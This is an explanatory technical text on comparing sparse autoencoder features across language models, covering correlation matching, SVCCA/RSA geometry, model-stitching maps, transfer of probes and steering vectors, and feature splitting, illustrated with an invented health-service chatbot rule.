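| Where the match comes from | SlimPajama (mixed text) | GitHub code | OpenWebText (web pages) |
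|---|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia, another SAE seed | 0.806 | 0.806 | 0.81 |
| Pythia trained from another seed | 0.725 | 0.782 | 0.76 |
| Mamba | 0.681 | 0.745 | 0.74 |

The SlimPajama figures are the main results of the published paper. An earlier version (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2024) used OpenWebText and reported 0.74 for Mamba.

The change of architecture accounts for only a small part of the shortfall from a perfect correlation. On SlimPajama, the average correlation is 0.19 below 1 when only the SAE seed changes. Changing the language model's seed lowers it by another 0.08, and replacing Pythia with Mamba lowers it by a further 0.04. This last figure may slightly understate the effect of architecture, because Mamba has twice as many layers and so offers twice as many candidate matches.

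More than 55% of Pythia's features had a match in Mamba with a correlation above 0.7, and more than 25% had one above 0.95 (over 30% in the earlier version). Neurons matched far less well, with an average best correlation of 0.29 and fewer than 15% above 0.4. The earlier version describes this as almost no similarity, which is too strong, since random matching gave 0.08.

Matched features also tended to lie at similar relative depths. The best match for a feature in Pythia's layer 3, for example, was most likely to be around Mamba's layer 6. Nothing in the procedure favours such matches, so this pattern is further evidence that many pairs are genuine. A search could also save computation by starting with the layers around the expected depth.

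Mamba's average stayed slightly below the second Pythia's when Wang and colleagues changed the L1 penalty, doubled the dictionary size or switched to TopK SAEs. TopK lowered all three averages, to 0.643 for Mamba, 0.680 for the second Pythia and 0.726 for the other SAE seed. This fits the previous section's finding that TopK dictionaries agree less than L1 dictionaries. With models of 2.8 billion parameters, the averages rose to 0.792, 0.847 and 0.878, in the same order. Larger models may therefore be easier to match, though this was one comparison and even these models are small by current standards.

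### How the measurement affects the result

A feature's best match in another model may itself have a different best match, so averages depend on which model the search starts from. Wang and colleagues repeated their experiment with RWKV-169M, a model that combines elements of Transformers and older recurrent networks, and searched in both directions.

| Features from | Matched in Pythia | Matched in Mamba | Matched in RWKV |
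|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Mamba | 0.74 | | 0.71 |
| RWKV | 0.49 | 0.55 | |

Mamba's features have better matches in Pythia than Pythia's have in Mamba. Wang and colleagues attribute this to Mamba's larger share of early layers, whose features are simpler and easier to match. RWKV's features have poor matches in both other models, although those models' features match fairly well in RWKV. In an earlier version of their paper, Wang and colleagues suggest that the training of the SAEs may explain RWKV's lower figures, and they don't claim that Mamba resembles a Transformer more than RWKV does. The health service moving its chatbot rule needs the search that starts from model A's features, because a high average in the other direction would not help if the three features in the rule had no counterparts.

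The results also depend on the choice of text. The average for Mamba rises by 0.06 from SlimPajama to GitHub code, a larger difference than the 0.04 gap between Mamba and the second Pythia on either corpus. On OpenWebText, that gap shrinks to 0.02. If the researchers retrained the SAEs for each corpus, part of this variation comes from the dictionaries, but a correlation always describes how features behave on a particular sample. Suppose one feature responds to medical advice and another to any mention of a hospital. In a sample where the two always occur together, the features could correlate almost perfectly, and the difference between them would appear only on other text, such as a question about headache tablets.

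Matching rare features requires more text. Bricken and colleagues' feature for the journal PLOS ONE is active on 0.02% of tokens, or about 200 times in a million tokens. A feature for requests for patient consent could easily be rarer. If it is active only once in the sample, any feature of model B that is active only on that same token has a correlation of exactly 1 with it, however differently the two features behave on other text. Gurnee and colleagues used 100 million tokens, but computing every pairwise correlation on that much text takes a lot of computation. The health service could instead add many medical conversations to its sample. The correlations would then be less representative of ordinary web text, but the rule has to work on the chatbot's conversations.

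Choosing the maximum also biases the result upwards, because the highest correlation among 589,824 unrelated candidates will still be positive. The size of this bias depends on how often the features are active. For features whose values vary throughout a million independent tokens, chance correlations are typically about 0.001, and the largest among all the candidates would be only about 0.005. But if every feature is active on just five random tokens out of the million, about 15 candidates will share one token with the model A feature by chance, and each will have a correlation of about 0.2.

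Neighbouring tokens in real text are not independent, so it is safer to measure the bias than to calculate it. The random-rotation baseline that Gurnee and colleagues subtracted measures it for neurons. Wang and colleagues matched Pythia's features with those of a random SAE that had the same number of features and sparsity as the Mamba SAE. From 16 repetitions, they estimated that the average best correlation would exceed 0.196 less than 1% of the time. The averages in their main experiment are clearly not due to chance. However, a baseline for the average does little to rule out a false match for a single rare feature.

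Finally, the two lists must refer to the same pieces of text. Pythia and Mamba share a tokenizer, so their lists align automatically. Gurnee and colleagues name differences between tokenizers as an obstacle to comparing model families. One solution is to divide the text into windows that both models can use, such as words or sentences, and record each feature's highest activation in each window. Longer windows allow for more misalignment, but they also make unrelated features look more alike, since two features can be active in the same sentence for different reasons.

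Comparing activations over windows of tokens might help even when the models share a tokenizer. Wang and colleagues found that Mamba, when continuing a repeated sequence, often writes information about a token into its running state only at the next token. They did not report this delay in the matched features, but if a feature did respond one token late, a token-by-token correlation could miss the match.

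### What a correlation of 0.74 leaves unexplained

An average of 0.74 sounds high, but the square of the correlation gives a better idea of how well one feature can stand in for another. Suppose the engineers try to predict the activation *a* of a feature in model A from the activation *b* of its match in model B, using the best straight line. The share of the variance in *a* that the line leaves unexplained is

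$$1 - r^2 = 1 - 0.74^2 \approx 0.45$$

At the published average correlation of 0.681, a feature's activations leave 54% of the variance in its match's activations unexplained. Even at 0.806, the average for two SAEs trained on the same model, 35% remains unexplained.

These percentages apply to a feature with the average correlation, and many features are far from it. More than a quarter of Pythia's features have a match in Mamba with a correlation above 0.95, where less than 10% of the variance is unexplained. The remaining features must average below 0.6, since the overall average is 0.681. At a correlation of 0.6, the line leaves 64% of the variance unexplained.

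Unexplained variance can change what a rule does. In the example at the start of this section, feature Q has a correlation of 0.80 with medical advice, so the best line for predicting medical advice from Q leaves 36% of the variance unexplained. That line multiplies Q by 0.8 and predicts 1.6 for the first answer and 3.2 for the second, where the true values are 4 and 2. The health service's rule checks whether medical advice exceeds 2, which is true only in the first answer, but the prediction exceeds 2 only in the second. Changing the threshold can't fix this, because Q is stronger in the answer where medical advice is weaker.

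A modest correlation does not always cause such errors. If both features are far above their thresholds whenever they are active, the rule can make the same decisions in both models even if the features' exact strengths are unrelated. The engineers would learn more by comparing the rule's decisions in the two models on a set of answers than from the correlation.

### Simple features match best

Wang and colleagues inspected many of the pairs by hand. Those with a correlation close to 1 were mostly pairs of very simple features, active on a single token such as a punctuation mark, a digit or a prefix. Most matches for more complex features had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8. Pairs with very low correlations were mostly uninterpretable, with no visible pattern in the text that activated them.

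One of Wang and colleagues' moderately correlated pairs, with a correlation of 0.68, responds to the word "in". One feature's automatic label mentions places, while the other's mentions both times and places. In another pair, with a correlation of 0.36, one label describes kinds of intellectual works and the other describes long words related to books, videos and events. Wang and colleagues think complex features correlate less because two features can share a theme while each responds more strongly to different instances of it.

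Single-token features tend to match more closely across models. If two models share a tokenizer, a comma is the same token in both, so a feature that activates at a steady strength on every comma in one model will correlate almost perfectly with a feature that does the same in the other. This match shows that both models detect commas, as almost any language model would. It is weak evidence that they also share a concept such as informed consent.

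To check the pattern on more features, the researchers asked GPT-4o to score each feature's complexity from its ten strongest examples. A score of 1 meant a single token, 3 meant a phrase or category, and 4 meant something like return statements in computer code. Simpler features had higher correlations with both Mamba and the second Pythia. But the scores are rough, since they explained only 29% of the variation in human experts' ratings of 64 features.

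The link with complexity makes low correlations hard to interpret. A feature with a best correlation of 0.4 might have no real counterpart in Mamba, or it might be a complex feature whose counterpart activates on different examples, so Wang and colleagues could not identify any feature specific to one architecture. They tried to remove the effect of complexity by subtracting each feature's best correlation in the second Pythia from its best correlation in Mamba. The difference was smaller than 0.05 for more than 60% of features, and they concluded that these features are consistently present in both architectures. That conclusion is too strong, because a feature whose best correlation is only 0.15 in both models also has a difference of zero.

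The health service's three features are all closer to the complex end. If their matches have correlations between 0.3 and 0.8, a straight line will leave 36% to 91% of the variance unexplained, and the correlations alone won't be enough to determine which matches are usable.

This seems to conflict with Gerasimov and colleagues' finding that GPT-2's unstable features often respond to surface patterns. If simple features match best between models, one might expect them to be the most stable when only the SAE changes.

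Part of the answer is that surface patterns can be over-represented among unstable features and still account for many of the stable ones. Gerasimov and colleagues found about five times as many stable features as unstable ones. If their labels are representative, the percentages in the previous section imply that unstable features with "substring" in their labels make up about 3.9% of the dictionary, and stable ones about 5.7%. The two studies are also partly describing different features, since a feature for one complete token is different from a feature for a fragment that occurs in many words.

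The studies also count matches differently. Gerasimov and colleagues required a similar decoder direction in a dictionary for the same layer, whereas Wang and colleagues required similar activations and searched every layer. If a new dictionary lacks a separate feature for some token, Wang and colleagues' search can still find one in a neighbouring layer. It can also pair features that are active on the same token but have quite different directions.

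Consistent with the GPT-2 finding, Wang and colleagues found that when only the SAE seed changed, single-token features had a lower average correlation than features with a complexity score of 2, which respond to one word across different spellings or languages. Single-token features therefore had an advantage only when the language model changed too.

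## Comparing feature directions when models have different coordinates

Activation correlations don't account for decoder directions, which the health service would need to make model B ask for consent more often. Cosine similarity works well for comparing directions in two dictionaries of one model, but not across models, whose coordinates differ. Researchers instead compare how features are arranged within each model, or fit a map from one model's activation vectors to the other's.

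### Why the cosine fails

Vectors from different models often have different numbers of entries, such as 2,304 in Gemma 2 2B and 3,584 in Gemma 2 9B. Padding the shorter vectors with zeros would allow a cosine to be calculated, but the result would be meaningless because entries at the same position in the two models are unrelated.

The same problem arises when the models have the same width. Suppose another training run of the invented two-dimensional model from the first section produces a model B that computes exactly the same things, but with every internal vector turned by 90 degrees.

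| Feature | Direction in model A | Direction in model B |
|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Expressed uncertainty | (0.6, 0.8) | (−0.8, 0.6) |
| Request for consent | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) |

Each feature has a cosine of 0 with its true counterpart, but model A's consent feature has a cosine of 1 with model B's medical-advice feature. An engineer who trusted the cosine would therefore swap two parts of the rule. Such false matches are unlikely with hundreds of dimensions, where an arbitrary rotation leaves nearly every cosine close to zero, as in Lim and colleagues' rotation test.

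One approach is to compare when features are active instead of comparing their directions. *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (2026) does this for Pythia-70M, which has 512 dimensions, and Mamba-130M, which has 768, by recording only whether each feature is active on each of 10 million tokens. However, the rotation preserves the angles between features within a model, so those angles can be compared across models even when the directions can't. Medical advice and uncertainty have a cosine of 0.6 in both models, and uncertainty and consent have a cosine of 0.8 in both.

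### Measuring whether two arrangements agree

*Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Lan, Torr and colleagues, 2024) proposes that dictionaries of different models may contain different features and still arrange them similarly. To test this, the researchers first match each feature to the one in the other model whose activations correlate with it most strongly.

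They then discard many of the pairs. A pair must have a correlation of at least 0.1, and the two features' lists of five most strongly activating tokens must share at least one word. They also remove features that peak on punctuation, spaces, line breaks or padding, because a match on such a token can hide a difference in meaning. A feature active on the exclamation mark in "I am BOB!" may respond to names, while one active on the exclamation mark in "that cat ate!" may respond to food. Finally, they remove many-to-one pairs, in which several features of one model have the same partner in the other.

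The decoder directions of the *n* surviving pairs form the rows of two matrices, *X* ($n \times d_A$) for model A and *Y* ($n \times d_B$) for model B. Row *i* of *X* and row *i* of *Y* are the directions of the two features in pair *i*. The matrices can have different numbers of columns, so the two models can have different widths.

Lan and colleagues' main measure is *singular value canonical correlation analysis* (SVCCA). It first reduces each matrix to its main directions of variation, which removes noise. It then looks for a direction *a* in the first model and a direction *b* in the second along which the paired features line up best:

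$$\rho_1 = \max_{a,\,b}\ \mathrm{corr}(Xa,\ Yb)$$

*Xa* is a list of *n* numbers that gives each feature's position along *a*, and *Yb* gives the partners' positions along *b*. The procedure then finds further pairs of directions, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and the score is the average of the top correlations. A score of 1 means that a linear transformation turns one arrangement into the other, at least in the main directions.

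Their other measure, *representational similarity analysis* (RSA), compares distances. For each model it computes the distance between every two features,

$$D_{ij} = \lVert x_i - x_j \rVert_2$$

and the score is the rank correlation between the two models' lists of distances. It is high if the features that lie close together in one model also do so in the other.

SVCCA and RSA both ignore rotations, but they treat stretching differently. Suppose that model B, besides rotating its vectors, had doubled the coordinate along which medical advice lies. By the first section's argument about the matrix *M*, the model could still behave exactly as before. But uncertainty, which used to lie closer to consent, would now lie closer to medical advice (the cosines are 0.55 for consent and 0.83 for medical advice). The rank correlation of the three distances would fall from 1 to 0.5. Such a change affects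 SVCCA less, because SVCCA can weight the coordinates of the two models differently. RSA is therefore the stricter test, and a low RSA score does not prove that two models work differently.

### Scores by model and layer

Lan and colleagues compared every layer that had an SAE in one model with every such layer in the other. Similarity scores were highest between middle layers. Layers 2 and 3 of Pythia-70M, which has six layers, were most similar to layers 4 to 7 of Pythia-160M, which has twelve. Early layers scored much lower, and the first layer of each model never showed a statistically meaningful similarity. Late layers scored in between.

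For layer 11 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 21 of Gemma 2 9B, the SVCCA score was 0.70 and the RSA score was 0.195. When Lan and colleagues shuffled the pairs at random as a baseline, the scores were 0.009 and 0.0004. For two versions of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, compared at layer 25, the SVCCA score was only 0.30. The highest SVCCA score between different models was 0.84, for Gemma 1 2B and a version of it that Google had fine-tuned to follow instructions, but their RSA score was only 0.25.

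These scores, like the match rates in earlier sections, should be compared with a seed baseline. When Lan and colleagues trained two SAEs from different seeds on Pythia-70M, the average SVCCA score for the same layer was 0.376, well below the 0.70 for two different Gemma models. They attribute the low score to training these SAEs on only 100 million tokens, about 1% of the data behind the public Pythia SAEs they used elsewhere, so the comparison doesn't show that SAEs match better across models than within one. On a one-layer model trained on children's stories, two seeds gave a score of 0.94. Without a same-model baseline for the Gemma SAEs, it is hard to tell how much of the gap between 0.70 and 1 comes from differences between the models.

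In a clearer check, Lan and colleagues trained SAEs on a copy of Pythia-70M with random weights and compared them with SAEs for the real model. Only about 1% of feature pairs passed the filters, and the scores were very low. The similarity between trained models therefore doesn't come only from the text they process.

### How many features survive the filters

The scores describe only the pairs that remain after filtering, and these are a minority. The table follows two comparisons through the filters.

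| | Pythia-70M layer 3 and Pythia-160M layer 5 | Gemma 1 2B layer 12 and Gemma 2 2B layer 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Features in each dictionary | 32,768 | 16,384 |
| Left after removing punctuation and similar features | 8,170 (25%) | 4,214 (26%) |
| Left after also removing many-to-one pairs | 4,796 (15%) | 3,553 (22%) |

Lan and colleagues report that 10% to 30% of features usually survive, and typically 20%. Their counts for Pythia are lower, averaging 13% across the 55 pairs of layers and ranging from 6% to 23%. The average for the two generations of Gemma is 18%. Only 7% survived in the Llama comparison, and 2% to 4% survived with the SAEs that Lan and colleagues trained themselves. About half survived between Gemma 1 2B and its fine-tuned version.

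These figures don't measure the share of features that have a counterpart. The filters remove punctuation features, which were among the easiest to match in the previous section. Each comparison also covers only one layer of each model, so it misses counterparts in other layers, which Wang and colleagues' search counted. And the text samples were small, with 30,000 tokens for Pythia and 22,500 for Gemma, so some rare features probably failed the filters only because they had too few examples.

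The filter might also remove the health service's consent feature. Requests for consent are usually questions, so the feature could easily activate most strongly on a question mark, and the filter removes any feature with even one question mark among its top five tokens.

### Groups of related features

Lan and colleagues also scored smaller groups of features that shared a theme. They asked GPT-4 for lists of words about themes such as time, nature and emotions, edited the lists by hand, and collected the surviving pairs in which the features' top tokens included words from a list. They compared the same layers as in the table above.

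| Theme | Pythia: pairs | SVCCA (shuffled) | Gemma: pairs | SVCCA (shuffled) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 228 | 0.59 (0.05) | 228 | 0.46 (0.06) |
| Calendar | 126 | 0.65 (0.07) | 105 | 0.54 (0.07) |
| Nature | 46 | 0.50 (0.12) | 51 | 0.30 (0.11) |
| Countries | 32 | 0.72 (0.14) | 21 | 0.39 (0.17) |
| People and roles | 31 | 0.50 (0.15) | 36 | 0.66 (0.15) |
| Emotions | 24 | 0.83 (0.15) | 35 | 0.60 (0.12) |

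All of these scores except the one for countries in Gemma (p = 0.07) are significantly higher than those for shuffled pairs. They are also higher than the scores for random sets of features of the same size. The shuffled scores rise as the groups shrink, because a few points are easier to line up by chance than many. The 0.83 for 24 emotion features is therefore less impressive than it looks next to the 0.59 for 228 time features.

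The themes are also loosely defined. A feature belongs to the emotion group if it responds strongly to one of the listed words, whether or not it has anything to do with emotion. In the Pythia models, the most common word among the top tokens of these features is "free", tied with "pain" in the smaller model.

RSA scores for the same Pythia groups were mostly low, such as 0.10 for time and 0.46 for emotions, but month names scored 0.76. Lan and colleagues cite earlier work that found features for the months arranged in a circle in several models. Such a regular shape would preserve the order of distances.

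### What similar geometry implies about one feature

An SVCCA score is calculated over a whole set of feature pairs, so it does not show which pairs are wrong. Different situations can also produce the same score. Suppose two models arrange their features identically, but 30% of the pairs are random mistakes. With many features, each canonical correlation, and therefore the score, would be about 0.7. The score could also be about 0.7 if every pair were right but the two arrangements agreed only roughly.

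The shuffled baseline doesn't help here because it tests only whether the pairing as a whole carries any information, and a pairing with many errors passes easily.

Matching errors between features with similar directions are especially hard to detect. The health service's rule depends on distinguishing medical advice from dosage instructions, but if these features have almost the same direction in both models, swapping their matches hardly changes any position or distance, so both scores stay almost the same.

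Good individual matches don't guarantee similar geometry. Lan and colleagues found sets of feature pairs with an average activation correlation of about 0.6 but an SVCCA score of only 0.03. In one comparison between the Pythia models, removing many-to-one pairs raised the score from 0.03 to 0.35. Lan and colleagues suggest that these pairs add noise by mapping a region of one model's space to a single point in the other's.

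The scores suggest that, in the middle layers, a linear transformation maps much of the arrangement of the surviving features as a group from one model onto the other. If so, it should be possible to learn such a transformation and use it to translate features between the models.

### Translating one model's activations into the other's

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, learn this transformation from the activation vectors themselves. They run the same text through a smaller model A and a larger model B and fit two *affine* maps, each of which multiplies a vector by a matrix and adds a constant vector:

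$$\mathrm{up}(x_A) = U x_A + u, \qquad \mathrm{down}(x_B) = V x_B + v$$

The training loss has four parts. Two penalise the difference between a translated vector and the other model's actual vector on the same token. The other two penalise the error after a round trip, from A to B and back or from B to A and back, so that each map approximately inverts the other.

An SAE for model A then becomes an SAE for model B in three steps: translate model B's vector down, apply model A's SAE, and translate the reconstruction back up. Because both maps are affine, the steps collapse into a single SAE. Writing σ for the SAE's activation rule, such as ReLU or TopK, and $b_{\text{dec}}$ for its output bias,

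$$z = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}V\,x_B + W_{\text{enc}}v + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x}_B = U W_{\text{dec}}\,z + U b_{\text{dec}} + u$$

The new encoder is $W_{\text{enc}}V$ and the new decoder is $U W_{\text{dec}}$. A feature with direction $d_i$ in model A has direction $U d_i$ in model B and keeps its number. The health service could continue to use features 512, 3077 and 9140 if they still respond to medical advice, uncertainty and consent after the translation.

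In the example with the 90-degree turn, *U* would be that rotation, and it would carry (1, 0) exactly to (0, 1). Maps between real models are less exact. Chen and colleagues tested how much information the maps preserve by starting the computation in one model and finishing it in the other. Going from GPT-2 small to GPT-2 medium gave a prediction loss of 3.08, about the same as the 3.07 of GPT-2 small alone. But going from Gemma 2 2B to Gemma 2 9B gave 3.28, worse than either model alone (2.52 and 2.36). The combined Pythia models also did worse than either model alone. Chen and colleagues describe prediction as close to the original performance, which fits the GPT-2 pair better than the other two.

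Round trips that started in the smaller model raised its loss by less than 1%. This is weak evidence about model B because these trips never use model B's own activations. The result mainly shows that the larger space can contain the smaller one.

### How well a transferred dictionary works

The transferred SAEs reconstruct model B's activations much less accurately than the original SAEs reconstruct model A's. The table shows Chen and colleagues' figures converted to explained variance, along with the rise in prediction loss when the reconstructions replace each model's activations.

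| Models | Explained variance, original | Explained variance, transferred | Rise in loss, original | Rise in loss, transferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M to 160M | 0.83 | 0.48 | 0.36 | 2.16 |
| GPT-2 small to medium | 0.89 | 0.61 | 0.08 | 0.96 |
| Gemma 2 2B to 9B | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.85 |

Part of the reason is that features from a model with 2,304 dimensions can span at most 2,304 of Gemma 2 9B's 3,584 dimensions after translation, so the transferred dictionary cannot represent anything in the remaining 1,280. Model B may also have learned concepts that model A lacks. A rule on transferred features could not include these concepts, but a rule written for model A would not include them anyway.

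Chen and colleagues used a transferred SAE as the starting point for training an SAE on Pythia-160M. They reached about 90% explained variance with 30% to 50% less computation than when starting from random weights. This comparison includes the computation for fitting the maps, which is about 1% of that needed to train a full SAE, but it assumes that the smaller model's SAE already exists. For small dictionaries, starting from a transferred SAE saved no computation.

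The features also turned less during this training than features that started from random directions. This could help the health service, since a feature that starts as a translation of feature 512 and barely moves is likely to keep its meaning. But a match between the two features would be poor evidence that the models share features, because the second dictionary started with features translated from the first.

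The map also makes cosine similarity usable again. Once the engineers have translated the medical-advice direction into model B's coordinates, they can compare it with every direction in a dictionary trained on model B alone. The comparison depends on the map's accuracy, and the loss used to train the map depends mostly on whatever accounts for most of the variation in the activations. A concept that rarely occurs in ordinary web text contributes little to that loss, so its translation is probably less reliable.

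### Which features, probes and steering vectors transfer

To see which features transfer well, Chen and colleagues multiplied each feature's activation by its direct effect on the score of the next token, then correlated this product before and after the transfer. They also had a language model rewrite sentences, keeping the structure but changing the content, as in "I bought apples, bananas, and pears" and "John fostered cats, dogs, and fish." They called a feature *structural* if it was active in every version, for example on the last comma of a list, and *semantic* if it was active in only some.

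In GPT-2, structural features transferred fairly consistently, while semantic features tended to transfer either very well or very badly. Chen and colleagues suggest that larger models use their extra dimensions mostly for more specific meanings and handle the basic structure of language much as smaller models do. They note that the sorting of features into structural and semantic is noisy. The health service's three features would presumably be semantic, so the service would have to test each one.

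Chen and colleagues could go beyond correlation for a few features with a recognisable function, and check whether they kept it in a larger model. Two features in GPT-2 small have large directions that barely affect which token the model predicts, so they mainly regulate its confidence. Both kept these properties in GPT-2 medium. Another feature makes an attention head attend to the start of the text, which in effect switches the head off. It did the same to a head in GPT-2 medium, but Chen and colleagues also observed it switching attention on there.

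*Probes* are simple classifiers that detect a concept from a model's activations. Chen and colleagues trained probes on up to 50 SAE features of Pythia-70M and applied them to translated activations from Pythia-160M. Without retraining, the probes did much better than chance on most of the eight datasets, but poorly at recognising programming languages and human languages. When the researchers kept the same features and retrained only the probe, accuracy came close to that of a probe built on Pythia-160M's own SAE. In these cases the features had carried over the information, and only the probe's weights needed adjusting. The health service might similarly keep its three features and use examples from model B to reset the thresholds of 2 and 1.

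*Steering vectors* are directions that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. For each of 20 European languages, Chen and colleagues computed a direction that makes a Gemma model answer in that language instead of English, then translated the direction into the other model's coordinates. The table shows how often the answers were in the intended language for some of these languages.

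| Language | 9B, own vector | 9B, vector from 2B | 2B, own vector | 2B, vector from 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 85% | 83% | 81% | 79% |
| Spanish | 80% | 69% | 74% | 69% |
| Swedish | 79% | 31% | 69% | 48% |
| Greek | 87% | 4% | 85% | 48% |
| Czech | 55% | 0% | 42% | 2% |
| French | 9% | 69% | 83% | 77% |

Across all 20 languages, the average success rate in the 2B model fell from 54% with its own vectors to 29% with translated ones. In the 9B model it fell from 32% to 22%. However, the 9B model's own vectors were an inconsistent baseline, because they failed for French, Dutch, Italian and Portuguese, where the translated vectors worked. Transfer was better for languages common in web text, as expected if the maps are most accurate for common material.

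Steering towards a requested format transferred less well. Chen and colleagues suspect the cause is the special tokens that mark turns in a conversation. They trained their maps on web text, which doesn't contain these tokens. A chatbot's input contains many of them, so the health service should fit its maps on conversations in the chatbot's own format.

All of these experiments pair models that belong to the same family and share a tokenizer. Fitting the maps requires vectors from both models for the same token, and Chen and colleagues leave models from different families to future work.

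### Methods for layers of the same model

Two other methods match features between layers of a single model. One is SAE Match, which Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024), in *Mechanistic Permutability*, tested on Gemma 2. It needs no text at all. It looks for the reordering *P* of one dictionary that brings its decoder directions as close as possible to those of the other:

$$P = \arg\min_{P} \sum_i \big\lVert d^{(A)}_i - d^{(B)}_{P(i)} \big\rVert^2$$

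Activation vectors grow from layer to layer, so the method first multiplies each direction by the activation threshold its SAE learned for that feature. It then divides the encoder weights by the same number, which keeps the SAE's output unchanged. This *folding* improved the matches. Even so, a language model that compared the features' labels found almost no pairs with the same meaning in the first ten or so layers.

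SAE Match depends on the coordinate system that the layers of one model share through the residual stream. To use it on two models, an engineer could translate model A's directions with a map like Chen and colleagues' and then run SAE Match. But fitting the map requires text, so the method would lose its main advantage of not needing any. The two dictionaries would also need the same number of features, unless the matching were changed to leave some features unmatched.

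Cao, Do and Thai (2026), in *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression*, avoid comparing decoder directions. They represent a feature by the tokens on which it is most active, each weighted by its share of the total activation. To compare features from two layers, they look up the activation vectors of all these tokens in just one of the layers. The distance between two features is the smallest cost of moving the weights of one onto the tokens of the other:

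$$D(i,j) = \min_{\pi} \sum_{p,\,q} \pi_{pq}\; c(z_p,\ z_q)$$

Here $\pi_{pq}$ is the weight moved from token *p* to token *q*, and $c(z_p, z_q)$ is the cost of the move, which is low if the two tokens have similar activation vectors.

In the example from the previous section, the medical-advice feature has activations of 4 and 2 in two answers, so its weights are 2/3 and 1/3. Feature P has the same weights, so its distance from the medical-advice feature is zero. Feature Q has weights of 1/3 and 2/3, and feature R has all its weight on the first answer. Matching either Q or R to the medical-advice feature requires moving a weight of 1/3 from one answer to the other, so both are equally far from it, although their correlations with it were 0.80 and 0.89. If the model's representations of the two answers are similar, both distances are small. Two features can therefore match even if they never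 peak on the same token, for example if one is strongest on "aspirin" and the other on "ibuprofen".

A language model judged 59% of this method's matches between layers 12 and 13 of Gemma 2 2B to be similar in meaning, compared with 17% for SAE Match. Between layers 12 and 25, the figures were 34% and 7%. These judgments are based on automatic captions for 100 features, so they test only whether the features' labels agree. When Cao and colleagues replaced features with their matches and measured the effect on the model's predictions, the methods hardly differed.

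The method would need less adaptation than SAE Match to compare two models. If both models use the same tokenizer, the engineers can take the tokens that activate model B's feature and look up model A's activation vectors for those tokens, without translating any coordinates. If the tokenizers differ, they would need to use common windows of text, as they would for correlations. Cao and colleagues tested the method only within single models, so its accuracy between models is unknown.

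## Features that split, merge or have no counterpart

Matching by activation correlation or decoder direction pairs one feature with one other feature. That works only if the two dictionaries divide concepts the same way, and often they don't. Looking for a feature of model A in model B's dictionary has four possible outcomes, shown in these invented examples.

| Outcome | Model A's dictionary | Model B's dictionary |
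|---|---|---|
| One-to-one | Expressed uncertainty | Expressed uncertainty |
| One-to-many (splitting) | Days of the week | Monday, Tuesday and so on, seven features in all |
| Many-to-one (merging) | Medical advice; medical news | Anything medical |
| None | Request for consent | Nothing similar |

When one feature in model A splits into several in model B, matching from B to A merges those several into one. If medical advice splits into four features in model B, the health service's engineers can rewrite their rule to check whether any of the four exceeds a threshold. But if model B's dictionary merges medical advice with medical news, no threshold on the merged feature will separate the two.

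### Why a split feature can look like a missing one

Suppose model A's weekday feature has an activation of 1 on every name of a day and 0 elsewhere, and that such names make up a fraction *p* of all tokens. Model B has *m* features instead, each with an activation of 1 on one name, and all the names are equally common. Each of model B's features is then active on a fraction *p/m* of tokens, always together with the weekday feature, and its correlation with that feature is

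$$r = \frac{\frac{p}{m} - p\cdot\frac{p}{m}}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}\,\sqrt{\frac{p}{m}\left(1-\frac{p}{m}\right)}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{m-p}} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{m}}$$

The approximation holds because *p* is small. For seven days the correlation is 0.38, so any one day's feature leaves 86% of the variance in the weekday feature unexplained, even though the seven features sum exactly to the weekday feature. Model B may therefore have the concept even if the best match has a low correlation.

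With a threshold of 0.7, the weekday feature and all seven of its counterparts would count as unmatched. Even a split into three equal parts gives a correlation of 0.58. Uneven splits are easier to miss because the largest part can look like a one-to-one match. If one of model B's features covers a share *q* of the weekday tokens, its correlation with the weekday feature is about √*q*, so a feature that covers 90% of them scores 0.95.

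Comparing decoder directions can reveal some splits that correlations miss. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (Muchane, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) builds on earlier evidence that language models represent a narrow concept as a broad one plus an offset, so that the vector for "corgi" is the vector for "dog" plus a corgi-specific offset. If the offset is perpendicular to the dog vector and equally long, the cosine between corgi and dog is 0.71, however many breeds there are. But comparing directions between two models first requires a map from one model's coordinate system to the other's.

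### Larger dictionaries split features and add new ones

Dictionary size is the best-known cause of splitting. Bricken and colleagues' base64 feature split into three features that respond to letters, digits and encoded ordinary text, respectively. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested whether the extra features of a larger dictionary are all refinements of this kind. They trained eight SAEs, ranging from 768 to 98,304 features, on layer 8 of GPT-2 with an L1 penalty.

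*SAE stitching* inserts a feature from a larger dictionary into a smaller one and measures the change in reconstruction error. If the error falls, the feature adds information that the smaller dictionary lacked and is called a *novel* feature. If the error rises, the smaller dictionary already had that information, and the reconstruction now includes it twice. Such a feature is called a *reconstruction* feature. It can still be useful if it replaces its counterparts in the smaller dictionary instead of being added alongside them.

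Testing every combination of features would take too long, so Leask and colleagues sorted them by their highest cosine similarity to any feature in the smaller dictionary, with a threshold of 0.7 for GPT-2. Of the 1,536 features in their second-smallest dictionary, 657 (43%) had no close match among the 768 in the smallest. One of these responds to the phrase "make sure", and its nearest neighbours in the smaller dictionary have cosine similarities of about 0.3. When that feature is active, the smaller dictionary's error rises by 0.589, compared with 0.293 for the larger one. Adding all the features below the threshold to the smaller dictionary reduced its error by almost 10%.

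Between dictionaries of equal size, 94% of features had a match. This is much higher than Paulo and Belrose's 42%, but they used TopK SAEs and a stricter matching rule. The 43% figure is more important for comparing models, because two dictionaries of different sizes can have a large share of features with no counterpart even when both come from the same model.

Some features of the larger dictionaries closely resembled several features of a smaller one. Leask and colleagues explain this with an imagined network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary can learn six features, one for each colour and shape, and use two for each object, such as blue and square. A larger one can learn a feature for each of the nine combinations and use one for each object, which the sparsity penalty favours.

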